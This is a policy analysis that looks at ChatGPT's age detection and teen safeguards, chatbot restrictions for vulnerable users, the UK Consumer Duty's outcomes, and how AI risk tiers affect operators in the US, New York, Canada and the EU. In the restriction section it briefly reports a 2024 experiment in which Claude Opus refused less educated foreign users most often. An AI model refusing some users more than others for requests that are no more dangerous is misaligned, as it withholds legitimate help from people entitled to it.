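ChatGPT's age-detection software makes mistakes in both directions. At times it classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a rate like that would misclassify about 12 million of them. The software also put some adults in the teen version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes their annoyance at having to provide more personal details to get out.

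An adult can usually correct the error through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. The selfie check can also be wrong. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites a mean error of 3.08 years recorded by the US standards agency NIST, so software could easily take a 20-year-old for 17. Some services allow for this by asking anyone who looks under 25 for further proof, which means many young adults have to find a passport.

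An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version notices the limits and has a reason to complain. A 15-year-old mistakenly placed in the adult version has no such reason, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that parents cannot verify a teenager's age on the teenager's behalf. Mistakes about teenagers are therefore likely to last longer, which is a good argument for treating users of uncertain age as teenagers, as long as adults can easily leave the teen version.

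According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults moved into the teen version by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time. For other accounts, the availability of this option varies, and a bug in the mobile app showed it to people who could not use it. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or document used for verification, and that Persona, the company that handles the checks, deletes them within seven days.

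More adults will face age checks because new Californian laws extend them to AI chatbots (McConvey, 2026, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*). The checks are worth the inconvenience only if the children's version protects children, and in the tests mentioned earlier, Common Sense Media found that the guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens were not working as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

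### What restriction takes away

Harm done by a chatbot can lead to a lawsuit or a news story, but the company doesn't see the help that a restriction prevents, because someone who gets a refusal and closes the app drops out of its records.

Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots supported isolated people and, in documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. It is unclear from these cases how the students would have fared without the chatbot, and their satisfaction isn't conclusive either if dependence can also feel like things going well. Still, a rule that removed warmth from every reply would take something away from people like them, who have few substitutes.

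Xu and colleagues expect some people who lose access on a supervised service to move to open-weight models or role-play communities where nobody is checking, but they don't estimate how many. If one user in twenty moved, the restriction could still reduce harm overall. If most of the lonely users moved, it would mainly hide them from oversight.

A model can also refuse some people more often than others even when their requests are no more dangerous. In the 2024 experiment, Claude Opus refused less educated foreign users most often.

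When somebody is in immediate danger, Xu and colleagues want a chatbot to interrupt the conversation, say plainly that the matter is urgent and explain how to get emergency help. They worry that a soothing reply will delay the person in getting that help. A bare refusal, by contrast, ends the conversation without helping the person and can confirm a belief that nobody will listen.

OpenAI's plan for an "Adult Mode" raised the question of whether to lift a restriction rather than add one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended erotic chats for adults by saying, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." According to The Decoder, the company's wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan because it could lead to emotional dependence and minors would find a way in. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026.

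Altman also suggested that the feature would increase revenue. That is a reason to examine his argument closely, but not to dismiss it, since most adults can decide for themselves what to read. The strength of the board's point about minors depends on the age check's error rate. If the check misses 12% of minors, giving adults this freedom puts children at risk. A more accurate check would make it easier to leave adults alone.

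### Children, adults in crisis and adults with lasting conditions

For children, age alone justifies some restrictions, even without any sign of danger, because the harm may never show in a conversation, parents can agree to limits on a child's behalf, and the limits end at a known age. Perske's argument still applies, more strongly at 17 than at 8. Teenagers need practice in handling persuasive AI before the limits end, and a filter on self-harm content would fail a girl it was meant to protect if it also turned her away when she described hurting herself last night.

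The reason for stepping in is different when an adult is in crisis. Someone who has taken an overdose may have only minutes to get help, the damage may be permanent, and most survivors would probably not resent the interruption. Xu and colleagues are less clear about what to do when the person insists that nothing is wrong. They want chatbots to treat what people say about themselves as evidence, but they also warn that apparent consent does not prove that a decision is the person's own. Together, these two positions could let software override anyone whose account or consent seemed doubtful. Limiting overrides to short, reversible steps that prevent irreversible harm would remove much of this danger.

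Some adults could decide in advance when they want extra protection. A person with bipolar disorder might choose, while well, that the chatbot should stop helping with large purchases if she starts writing at four in the morning about a business she is sure can't fail. Like the gambling block with a delay, this would restrict her with her agreement.

A lasting condition, such as chronic pain or long-term depression, does not by itself justify any restriction. Xu and colleagues call it a mistake to treat every conversation with such a person as an emergency. Someone who has lived with depression for twenty years and asks for a soup recipe should get the recipe, without a helpline number. She may want other changes, such as shorter answers on bad days, and she knows best what they are. The firm can otherwise protect her without interrupting her conversations, by testing the chatbot with profiles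 like hers. If she does reach a crisis, the firm has the same reason to interrupt her as it would anyone else, but only until the crisis ends.

The 17-year-old recovering from anorexia belongs to more than one of these groups. Until she turns 18, ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to reduce content that promotes unhealthy dieting. When her verified date of birth shows that she has turned 18, her account moves to the adult version, where OpenAI lets users choose any extra safety settings. She will still have the same illness, so the company could offer her those settings before the move and explain what each one does, leaving her to decide whether to keep the protection.

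## Did the Consumer Duty change how firms treat vulnerable customers?

Since the Consumer Duty began in July 2023, UK financial firms have had to do more to test products with people in difficulty and check later how they got on. This costs customers nothing, but firms have to be willing to do it. Most firms now have policies on vulnerable customers, and some have changed what their staff do, but it is much less clear that the customers are better off.

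A firm can adopt a better policy on vulnerable customers without changing its practices, and better practices don't always improve outcomes. If a bank adopts a policy of taking special care with bereaved customers, the policy has no effect until the bank changes a practice, for instance by sending every bereavement to a trained team. The new practice doesn't help a widow if the team takes six weeks to release the money she needs for the mortgage. A regulator can check the policy by reading a document and the practice by inspecting records, but to check the outcome it has to find out what happened to the customer.

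### What firms said they had done

The FCA's March 2025 review drew on a voluntary survey of 725 firms, which gave far more favourable answers to broad questions than to narrow ones.

| Broad claim | Specific step |
|---|---|
| More than 85% of firms in retail markets had taken significant action to consider vulnerable customers when designing products | 29% tested a product's impact on these customers and whether it met their needs |
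| 79% said senior leaders were actively involved | 39% had a formal body overseeing these customers' outcomes |
| 88% had taken full or strong action to train frontline staff and show staff how their role affects these customers | 54% of firms that trained other staff covered how vulnerability related to their particular jobs |

If both figures in the top row cover the same firms, at least 56% reported significant action on design but had not done this kind of testing. A firm that asked a disability charity to comment on a new savings account could fairly call that significant action, but it would not know whether disabled customers could use the account until some of them tried it.

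The contrast on leadership is weaker evidence of a problem, because the FCA accepts that small firms may not need a committee. The owner of a four-person mortgage broker, for example, can monitor customers without one. The FCA did find that firms with a formal body tended to measure and respond to outcomes better. Committees may help, or the firms that cared most may have been the ones that set them up.

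The figures for the whole industry are probably lower, since firms chose whether to take part. The survey was also taken only once, after the Duty began, so it doesn't show how much these firms had changed.

### What firms could prove

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 29 firms in 12 markets how they monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers. Most couldn't show that they did this effectively or that they acted on the results. Some had no clear idea what a good outcome would be for a customer with extra needs, so they had nothing to measure against. Several larger firms, including banks, were rebuilding their monitoring, so the FCA could not judge whether the new systems worked.

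According to Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers*, Chris Fitch of the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, said the failure to monitor outcomes or act on them was among the review's most significant findings. He also pointed to the lack of progress on product design.

Firms tended to use the data that was easiest to get. In the larger survey, 79% frequently used complaints and 78% used feedback from staff, but only 49% used feedback from vulnerable customers themselves. Just 29% looked at how many customers were referred for extra support or took it up. The FCA often found the 29 firms using call statistics, staff training records and the time taken to transfer money after a death.

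Transfer time is closer to an outcome than the other two, but it can still mislead. Suppose a bank transfers the money in 5 days for nine families out of ten, but takes 40 days for the tenth because the widow is too ill to bring her identity documents to a branch. The average is 8.5 days, which could look acceptable in a report to the board.

This example is close to what the FCA found when it asked seven banks and building societies how they handled bereavement and power of attorney, a legal arrangement that lets one person act for another. Staff at one firm told a customer to visit a branch to prove their identity when that wasn't feasible. Other staff stuck to the standard process with representatives who were acutely distressed. The FCA also found good practice. Some firms had a specialist team for all bereavement cases, and some had relaxed or removed call-time targets so that staff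 could spend longer with people who needed it.

A firm that can't produce evidence may still treat people well, but a regulator looking at its files can't tell it apart from a firm that has never checked. The firm may also be wrong about how well its customers are doing.

### What had moved by 2026

In 2026 the FCA published further findings on customers' understanding (March), firms' annual reports to their boards (April), product design (July) and outcomes monitoring (July).

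The clearest change was at board level. The Duty requires every firm to report each year on what its monitoring found and how it will respond. The FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024) reviewed the first round, and *Year 2 Consumer Duty Board Reports*, by Pearson, the regulator's head of consumer policy, compares it with the second. Boards now formally approve the reports, and most reports name a person responsible for each improvement. Many boards, however, left no adequate record of challenging what they read.

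Pearson also saw more evidence that firms were improving how they monitor vulnerable customers, partly by dividing them into more useful groups. But in the July review of outcomes monitoring, which included a survey of 56 firms, the FCA said some firms still had little evidence of how outcomes differed between groups of customers. The two findings are compatible, since firms can improve their monitoring and still have weaknesses in it.

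Testing with vulnerable customers seems to vary widely. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) draws on a survey of 38 firms in September 2025. One firm tested all communications about new products on a sample of vulnerable customers and redrafted the text until people correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points. A smaller firm tested its arrears letters and renewal webpage every fortnight with three to five customers, many of whom had little digital confidence or spoke English as a second language. Staff phoned them and asked them to read back the main features of their product. Repeat contact from customers fell after the firm revised the wording.

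Other firms did no testing with people who had accessibility needs, limited English or low financial capability. The FCA also saw little sign that all firms broke their results down by type of customer, so managers might see only an overall figure. The FCA chose its good examples for their quality, so they don't show how common good practice is.

The FCA surveyed another group of 38 firms on product design, and the law firm CMS summarises the results in its *FCA Review*. Almost all of these firms recorded feedback, queries and complaints, and many had begun to look at how customers used products and when they cancelled. "Many" of 38 firms can't be compared with the 36% of 725 firms that used data on customers' behaviour in the earlier survey. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA sets out how firms can improve design of financial products* (2026) reports that, three years into the Duty, the FCA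 judged that firms had improved how they design, monitor and distribute products. Adapting products for vulnerable customers remained a weak point, as Tuahene reported.

Firms were weakest at checking whether their remedies worked. CMS notes that several could show that a change was popular but not that it had left customers better off. One firm in the July monitoring review found that customers got unclear answers in its live chat, waited too long for identity checks and had to contact it repeatedly. It agreed to train staff, explain more clearly what would happen next and improve how it handed over difficult cases. Later evidence showed that it was still sending customers from one agent to another and did not always resolve complex issues the first time, so a report that listed only the agreed actions would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

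None of the 2026 reviews repeated the survey of 725 firms, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 29% who tested products. The FCA bases its view that firms improved on its supervisors' judgement of different samples. Supervisors read much evidence that outsiders don't see, but the FCA wrote the Duty and is also judging its success. Its reviews contain enough criticism to suggest that it isn't simply praising its own rules.

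### How customers fared

The Financial Lives survey covers customers' experience over the longest period. The Financial Conduct Authority examined a broad range of poor outcomes using the survey's 2020, 2022 and 2024 results, and concluded that vulnerable consumers "continue to report poor outcomes when compared with other consumers". In 2024, 61% of vulnerable customers felt there were suitable ways to contact their financial provider, compared with 72% of others.

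That gap existed before the Duty could have had much effect, and the trend for adults as a whole can't show whether it has since grown or shrunk. In 2022, 65% of all adults agreed that there were suitable ways to get in touch, and in 2024 the FCA found that 67% did. About half of adults have a characteristic of vulnerability, so the overall figure is roughly the average of the two groups. Two quite different histories fit it:

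| | Vulnerable, 2022 | Others, 2022 | Gap in 2022 | Gap in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the others improved | 61% | 69% | 8 points | 11 points |
| Only vulnerable customers improved | 58% | 72% | 14 points | 11 points |

The 2022 figures for each group are inferred for illustration. In the first scenario, the Duty's first year went badly for vulnerable customers, and in the second it went fairly well. Someone who saw only the two-point rise would report the same mild improvement in both.

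The same survey asked people about particular dealings with their providers. Vulnerable customers had more trouble with every task below.

| Task in the past year | Difficult or impossible for customers with a characteristic of vulnerability | For those with none |
|---|---|---|
| Switching provider | 25% | 14% |
| Closing or cancelling a product | 22% | 15% |
| Finding the right contact details | 23% | 16% |
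| Getting through to someone | 25% | 18% |
| Finding the right person to resolve a query | 25% | 18% |

Each percentage is a share of attempts, so people who gave up on the idea of switching aren't counted. The Duty is supposed to remove unreasonable barriers to these tasks. Switching had the widest gap, and customers with low financial resilience found it difficult or impossible 36% of the time. Some of those attempts may have failed because no other lender would accept the customer, a problem their current provider can't fix.

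Ease of contact also varied by channel. Customers found it easy to get through in 78% of contacts in person, 66% by phone and 60% by online chat, which included chatbots. This doesn't prove that chat was worse, because people may have used different channels for different problems. But it is a reason to check before moving vulnerable customers from a phone line to a chatbot.

The separate survey of 1,500 consumers that the FCA commissioned found larger gaps in questions about products. Among people who were not vulnerable, 75% agreed that it was easy to find suitable products, compared with 49% of those in poor health and 33% of those with low capability. Part of this gap would probably remain even if every firm behaved perfectly, since someone who struggles with numbers will find any comparison of mortgages hard. Slow responses are easier to blame on firms, but the gap there was smaller,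 with 16% of vulnerable customers reporting a slow response to an enquiry compared with 11% of others.

In the 20 interviews that the FCA published with that survey, firms had adapted their help to the person in every good experience and followed a more standard approach in every bad one. A chatbot could easily become a standard approach if the firm only tested it with typical customers.

The Consumer Duty Index comes from the polling company YouGov, not the regulator. It is a weighted score meant to indicate whether customers get good outcomes. The score was 55% for potentially vulnerable customers, ten points lower than for other customers, and 53% for people with low financial resilience. YouGov launched the index in 2024, so there is no score from before the Duty.

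All of the FCA's consumer figures come from the first half of 2024, less than a year after the Duty took effect. The Duty didn't cover closed products (those no longer on sale to new customers) until 31 July 2024. The figures are good evidence that vulnerable customers were worse off in the Duty's first year, but poor evidence of what it had achieved by 2026.

### Why complaints are a poor guide

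Complaint records are among the few sources with data from both before and after July 2023. The Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, publishes how many cases it receives and how often it upholds them (decides for the customer). The research firm Insurance DataLab compared these figures for three types of insurance, and Insurance Times published the results.

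| Type of insurance | New complaints per quarter, before → after | Share upheld, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 1,884 → 2,193 | 32% → 39% |
| Motor | Up more than 31%, to 3,646 | Up more than 10 points, to 40% |
| Travel | 779 → 871 | About 39% → just over 40% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of successful home insurance complaints, which rose 42%, from about 600 a quarter to about 855. Insurers also became slower at dealing with complaints themselves, closing 45% within three days in the two years after the Duty began, down from 49% in the two years before.

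These figures are evidence that the Duty didn't quickly improve insurance, but they don't show that it made it worse. Dan King, a co-founder of Insurance DataLab, warned against concluding that the Duty had failed, because many of the complaints would concern policies sold before it began. The Duty may also have raised the share of complaints upheld by giving customers stronger grounds for complaint, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share for travel insurance barely changed.

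Complaints can rise even when service improves. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers have a problem one year and 20% of them complain, making 200 complaints. The next year the bank fixes some causes, so only 800 customers have a problem, but it also makes its complaints form easier to find, so 30% of them complain. The bank now gets 240 complaints, even though fewer customers had a problem. A bank that hid the form behind a chatbot would get fewer complaints without fixing any problems.

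Most people who have a problem with a financial product don't complain. In 2024, according to the FCA, 33% of people who had a problem with insurance complained, as did 24% of those with a current account problem and 13% of those with a mortgage problem. Among those who didn't complain, 57% of insurance customers and 60% of mortgage customers thought nothing would happen if they did. People who tried to complain found the process difficult or impossible 57% of the time.

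Several firms in the FCA's 2026 work treated a lack of complaints as a sign that customers understood their products. The FCA rejected this as unreliable, even for small firms. The ombudsman's totals also don't separate vulnerable customers from everyone else, so they could rise because wealthy homeowners had learned to complain, while vulnerable customers' experience stayed the same.

In 2025 the consumer group Which? made a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a whole market that obliges the regulator to respond. It alleged "systemically poor outcomes" in home and travel insurance, and blamed them on firms failing to meet existing rules rather than on a lack of rules. Insurance Times reports that the FCA accepted that firms must do more but declined to launch a full market study. Which? campaigns for consumers and so has a reason to highlight failures, but the FCA's response suggests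 it was right about some of them.

### Why the Duty's effect is hard to isolate

No academic study seems to have estimated the Duty's effect on vulnerable customers. The simplest method, comparing firms that had to follow the Duty with similar firms that did not, is unavailable because the Duty began on the same day for every firm serving retail customers, apart from a delayed start for closed products.

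The Duty applied to products still on sale from July 2023, but to products closed to new customers only from July 2024. A researcher could check whether service improved faster during that year for pensions still on sale than for closed ones. The comparison would be partial, because closed pensions often belong to older customers and run on older computer systems, and a firm preparing to bring them under the Duty might have improved them early. Customers may also not know whether their product is closed, so the firms' records would be a better source of data than a survey.

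Comparing the years before and after the Duty is also difficult because no survey gives a clean baseline. The FCA's guidance on vulnerable customers was already a year old when the 2022 survey began, and firms had the final guidance on the Duty a year before it took effect. The 2020 survey came before both, but also before the pandemic. For some people who were not online, the FCA used home interviews in 2020 and telephone interviews from 2022. This change could affect the answers of the people at greatest risk of being missed.

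Household finances also changed between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, as prices rose sharply. A customer with no savings has a worse time with a lender when her rent goes up, even if the lender treats her no differently. Over the same period, the share of adults who felt a firm had offered them a product with a completely unreasonable price or terms rose from 10% to 16%. More insurance customers also reported problems, largely because their policies cost more than they had expected. Those higher costs could reflect poor treatment, more expensive repairs, or both.

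Such changes can hide a real benefit. Suppose the gap between vulnerable and other customers was 10 points before the Duty, and the rising cost of living would have widened it to 15 without any new rules. If the Duty held the gap to 11, it prevented four points of harm, but a simple before-and-after comparison would show the gap growing by one. They can also hide harm. If recovering wages would have narrowed the gap to 7 anyway, a fall from 10 to 8 would make the Duty look successful even though it had done slight harm.

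Firms' decisions about branches and phone lines also affect the results. Three in ten adults in the 2024 survey said that a provider had withdrawn the channel they preferred, and most of them had difficulty as a result. Louise, the woman who had not told any firm about her heart condition, doesn't use the internet and relies on a bank branch near her home. The FCA published the researchers' warning that she could find it harder to organise her money if she had to bank online. If the branch closed, her experience could get worse even if the bank's staff had become much better at spotting vulnerability.

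The Duty's effect on firms' policies is easier to establish than its effect on their practices. Firms produce Consumer Duty board reports because the Duty requires them. The FCA lists features that block gambling payments among its examples of good product design, but Starling and Monzo introduced theirs in 2018, five years before the Duty began. Other firms may have added them because of the Duty, because customers asked, or because their competitors already had them.

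The FCA says the Duty brought a "renewed focus among firms" on good outcomes for vulnerable customers. That is plausible, since directors who have to approve a yearly report on the subject will probably discuss it more often. But the claim is about attention rather than results, and in the same review the FCA found that most of the 29 firms could not show how they monitored what happened to those customers.

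## Does putting a system in a higher tier change what its operator does?

The Consumer Duty has no tiers, so its record can't show whether a higher tier makes an operator more careful. That evidence has to come from schemes that set a threshold and attach duties to one side of it.

Good evidence would compare similar systems just above and just below a tier cutoff, before and after classification. Suppose two benefits offices each spend 10 hours a month testing almost identical claims software. A scheme puts one office's software just above the cutoff and the other's just below. A year later, the office above the cutoff spends 40 hours a month on testing and the office below it spends 15. Both would probably have added about 5 hours anyway, so the tier seems to account for the other 25 hours added by the office above the cutoff. The comparison is unreliable if the offices chose their own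 tiers, since the one that accepted the higher tier may always have been more careful. Claimants also benefit from the extra testing only if somebody fixes the faults it reveals.

Operators can respond to a higher tier in ways that help customers or in ways that don't. The table uses the energy supplier's arrears chatbot as an example.

| Response | What the supplier might do | Effect on customers in debt |
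|---|---|---|
| Claim a lower tier | Describe the chatbot as giving information only, although staff act on its recommendations | None |
| Redesign to fit an exemption | Stop the chatbot setting up repayment plans, so that customers have to phone | Good if somebody answers the phone |
| Do the paperwork | Write an impact assessment and leave the chatbot as it was | None |
| Neglect lower tiers | Take testers off its other chatbots | Possibly none, but other customers may do worse |
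| Spend more | Pay for tests with customers who are ill or in debt | Good if the supplier fixes what the tests find |
| Involve senior people | Have a director hold back the launch until the chatbot mentions repayment plans | Good |
| Drop the project | Send customers back to the phone queue | Depends on the queue |

### American agencies and the high-impact class

The US federal government has the most useful record, because its agencies classify their own AI and publish inventories of it every year. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, 2026) followed individual systems through the inventories for 2023 to 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. They matched entries by title, description and office, because the entries have no lasting identification numbers, and checked doubtful pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses of AI in both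 the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

In 2024, agencies had classed 272 of these uses as affecting people's rights or safety. The government then merged the two labels into one, "high-impact", which covers the same kinds of effect. In the 2025 inventory, 44 of the 272 uses (16%) were not classed as high-impact, so agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies put 16 of the 44 in a category called "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a justification. They classed the other 28 as "not high-impact", which doesn't require one, and gave no reason for 18 of those.

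The written reasons often explained little. For all 32 of its entries in the "presumed" category, the Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restates the legal definition. One of these entries is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records search. The department described the tool's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025 but took it out of the top class. It had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and in 2025 the question no longer applied.

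This looks like self-classification into a lower tier, but agencies probably moved some systems up as well. Of the 1,045 matched uses that agencies had put outside the top class in 2024, 143 (14%) were not classed as "not high-impact" in 2025. The "presumed" category is too small to hold them all, so agencies probably moved at least some of them up. Agencies reclassified systems at a similar rate in both groups, as one would expect when a definition changes and officials look again. Some of the 44 may have been sensible corrections, but a reader can't tell which because the agencies didn't have to explain.

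Agencies also applied the high-impact label differently. According to FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, most put their chief AI officer in charge of finding high-impact uses, but some took far more elaborate steps than others. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445 uses classed as high-impact in the 2025 inventory (GovExec, 2026).

Das and colleagues found some near-identical systems in different tiers. PATTERN, which estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Federal Bureau of Prisons classed it as not high-impact, while the Office of Justice Programs, another part of the same department, classed it as high-impact. In principle, comparing the two offices could show whether the higher tier changes what an operator does, but that requires the same information from both. The inventory collects information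 on testing, training and appeals only for high-impact systems in use, so it has no such information from the Bureau of Prisons.

Tiering also hides neglect of systems in lower tiers. In 2025 the government moved common commercial products into a separate file, where each agency says whether it uses AI for tasks such as summarising reports. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the government didn't ask them there what data Copilot handles or who oversees it. The government also dropped a question it had asked agencies in 2024 about whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

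Even for high-impact systems, the duties had produced little documentation by the 2025 inventory. Agencies left the question about potential harms blank for 102 high-impact systems already in use, or 45% of them. They reported established training for the staff who operate such systems in only 18% of cases.

### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of how operators behave when a tier's duties take effect.

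Veterans Affairs is the clearest case. It had left the potential harms question blank for 94 systems in use. In its updated inventory, it filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 high-impact systems and moved four others back to development or retired them, which exempted them from the duties. These are probably the same 94 systems, in which case the deadline led the department to complete the record for 96% of them and withdraw the rest. FedScoop's examples of the 90 include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The completed forms may reflect years of testing that the department hadn't reported, or 810 answers written in a hurry.

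Other agencies responded differently:

- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the standards.
- The State Department retired one high-impact pilot. For its two remaining high-impact uses, it gave no information about appeals.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one laboratory as not high-impact, which ended their duties.
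- The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services posted no updates in time.

Reclassifying Copilot is easy to defend, since an office assistant that drafts emails at a laboratory seldom makes decisions about the public. But the agency faced a deadline, which gave it a reason to look only for systems that had been placed in too high a tier.

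Agencies could also have asked their chief AI officer for a waiver, but almost none did. FedScoop found one example, at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department hadn't classed as high-impact. Agencies that wanted to avoid the duties could more easily move a system to "not high-impact". They don't have to give a reason for that change, whereas the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report waivers. The small number of waivers therefore may not mean that agencies found the duties manageable.

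Homeland Security posted its update in July, months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department filled in most of the safeguard fields, changed the status of some systems it had listed as in use and retired others. Das and colleagues note that it retired four systems, including the Hurricane Score, which could lead officials to set stricter or looser requirements for a person.

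The Hurricane Score's earlier entries are a reason to be cautious about the official record. In 2024, the department named false positives and bias as risks and described a way to contest an outcome. A year later, it listed only false positives and said that the law ruled out appeals. It explained neither change, and the record doesn't explain why the tool was retired. The safeguards may have been too expensive for a tool of modest value, which would be a success for tiering, or the department may have had a replacement ready.

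In the same inventory, Homeland Security put a Palantir tool called ELITE in the "presumed" category. The department's reason, quoted by FedScoop, was that the tool only produces addresses, which are not the main basis for any decision with a significant effect. That may be literally true, but an address can determine whose door officers knock on. Das and colleagues raise the same problem with software that picks which cases staff examine first. They found that agencies classed only about half of such tools as high-impact.

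### New York's hiring law

New York City regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, an employer using a covered tool has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The law doesn't forbid biased tools. In effect, it creates two tiers, covered and not covered, and each employer decides which one its own tool belongs in.

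A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. A CV-scoring program is covered if it counts for 40% of the total and an interview and a written test count for 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the program, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test, the program is no longer covered. An applicant who gets 40 out of 100 from the program and 80 in both the interview and the test totals 64 under the old weights and 67 under the new ones. If the pass mark is 70, she is rejected either way, but the employer has to publish an audit only under the old weights.

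*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first systematic search for those audits. In autumn 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would, for up to half an hour each. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The researchers do not call the missing audits violations, because an outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one with no covered tool. They call this uncertainty "null compliance".

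The sample consisted mostly of firms that hire graduates of one university, so other employers may behave differently, but later evidence is similar. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for over a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, but much of that software may not score applicants.

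Some employers did change what they do. One said in *Null Compliance* that it uses AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, had heard of others that stopped using AI in hiring altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This is one lawyer's account of his clients, without numbers, but it suggests that a light duty can lead firms to drop a tool. Applicants may not have benefited, because some of Schulman's clients feared they would go back to recruiting through alumni networks and word of mouth.

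The law also influenced some people inside companies. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the legal definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. But several interviewees said clients had used the audit to improve how they handled data or to write down for the first time how a system worked. One said this document helped other staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. Auditors sell this kind of advice, so they have a reason to describe it as valuable, but their account is plausible. It is also the best evidence from New York that classifying a system can lead its operator to pay more attention to it, in addition to completing the required paperwork.

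Auditors told the researchers that some employers accepted the higher class and paid for an audit, then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report in which two groups had impact ratios below 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group, and American regulators often treat a figure under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Publishing a low ratio could help somebody sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits collected for *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that figure. Firms with good results were probably more willing to publish.

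Weak enforcement made it less risky for employers to stay silent. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its helpline about hiring software never reached the right department. A city spokesperson's 2024 statement that nobody had complained was therefore poor evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about.

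The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, its expected cost is $5,475, which may be less than the expected legal cost of publishing a bad audit. The city has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. If it follows through, comparing employers' conduct before and after 2026 would show whether the earlier failure was due to the tier or to the lack of compliance checks.

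### Canada and the European Union

Canada publishes its scores, so it would suit the comparison described at the start of this section better than New York, where audits are missing. A researcher could count how many systems score just below 50% of the maximum, where the stricter duties begin, and how many score just above. A surplus just below would suggest that departments adjust their answers. The researcher could then compare how often staff overrule the software on each side of the line.

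The assessments alone are not enough to answer the second question, because departments complete them before launch, when there is no conduct to report. Canada's separate register of government AI is not much help either. According to Das and colleagues' summary of their earlier study, the register emphasises technical capability and efficiency but has little about training, staff discretion or how departments deal with uncertainty. A new version is due by the end of 2026.

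Nobody can yet observe how operators behave under the European Union's duties for high-risk AI, because those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Firms may be preparing, but those that prepare early are unlikely to be typical.

There is some evidence of how much room firms will have when they classify their own systems. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI tried to sort 106 business uses of AI under the draft Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. Lawmakers have changed the text since then, and the Commission's guidelines should reduce the doubt. But if a large share of systems stays unclear, the number classified as high-risk will depend on what firms do when they are unsure, and classifying a system too low saves them money.

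### Older rules that sort firms

Regulators have sorted firms into classes for much longer than they have sorted AI systems, and firms respond to the thresholds. In France, firms with 50 or more employees have faced several costly duties, including setting up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that the number of firms drops sharply at 50 employees, with an unusually large number reporting 49 or slightly fewer.

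Some of those firms stayed small, but others may only have reported that they did. Researchers at Insee, the French statistics office, found in 2010 that the gap was much clearer in tax records than in payroll declarations, where a worker is harder to leave out. This matters for AI tiers because a firm that reports itself just below a threshold may not have changed anything. Regulators can compare two sources on headcount, but an AI operator's own assessment is often the only source on its risk.

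Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, is an example of neglect in a lower oversight tier. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, rated banks by how likely they were to fail and how much damage a failure would do. It considered Northern Rock unlikely to fail and planned to wait three years between full reviews. In September 2007, customers queued in the street to withdraw their money. The authority's internal audit concluded in 2008 that its supervision of the bank had been unacceptable. Part of the problem was that the favourable rating led to fewer of the visits that might have shown it was wrong.

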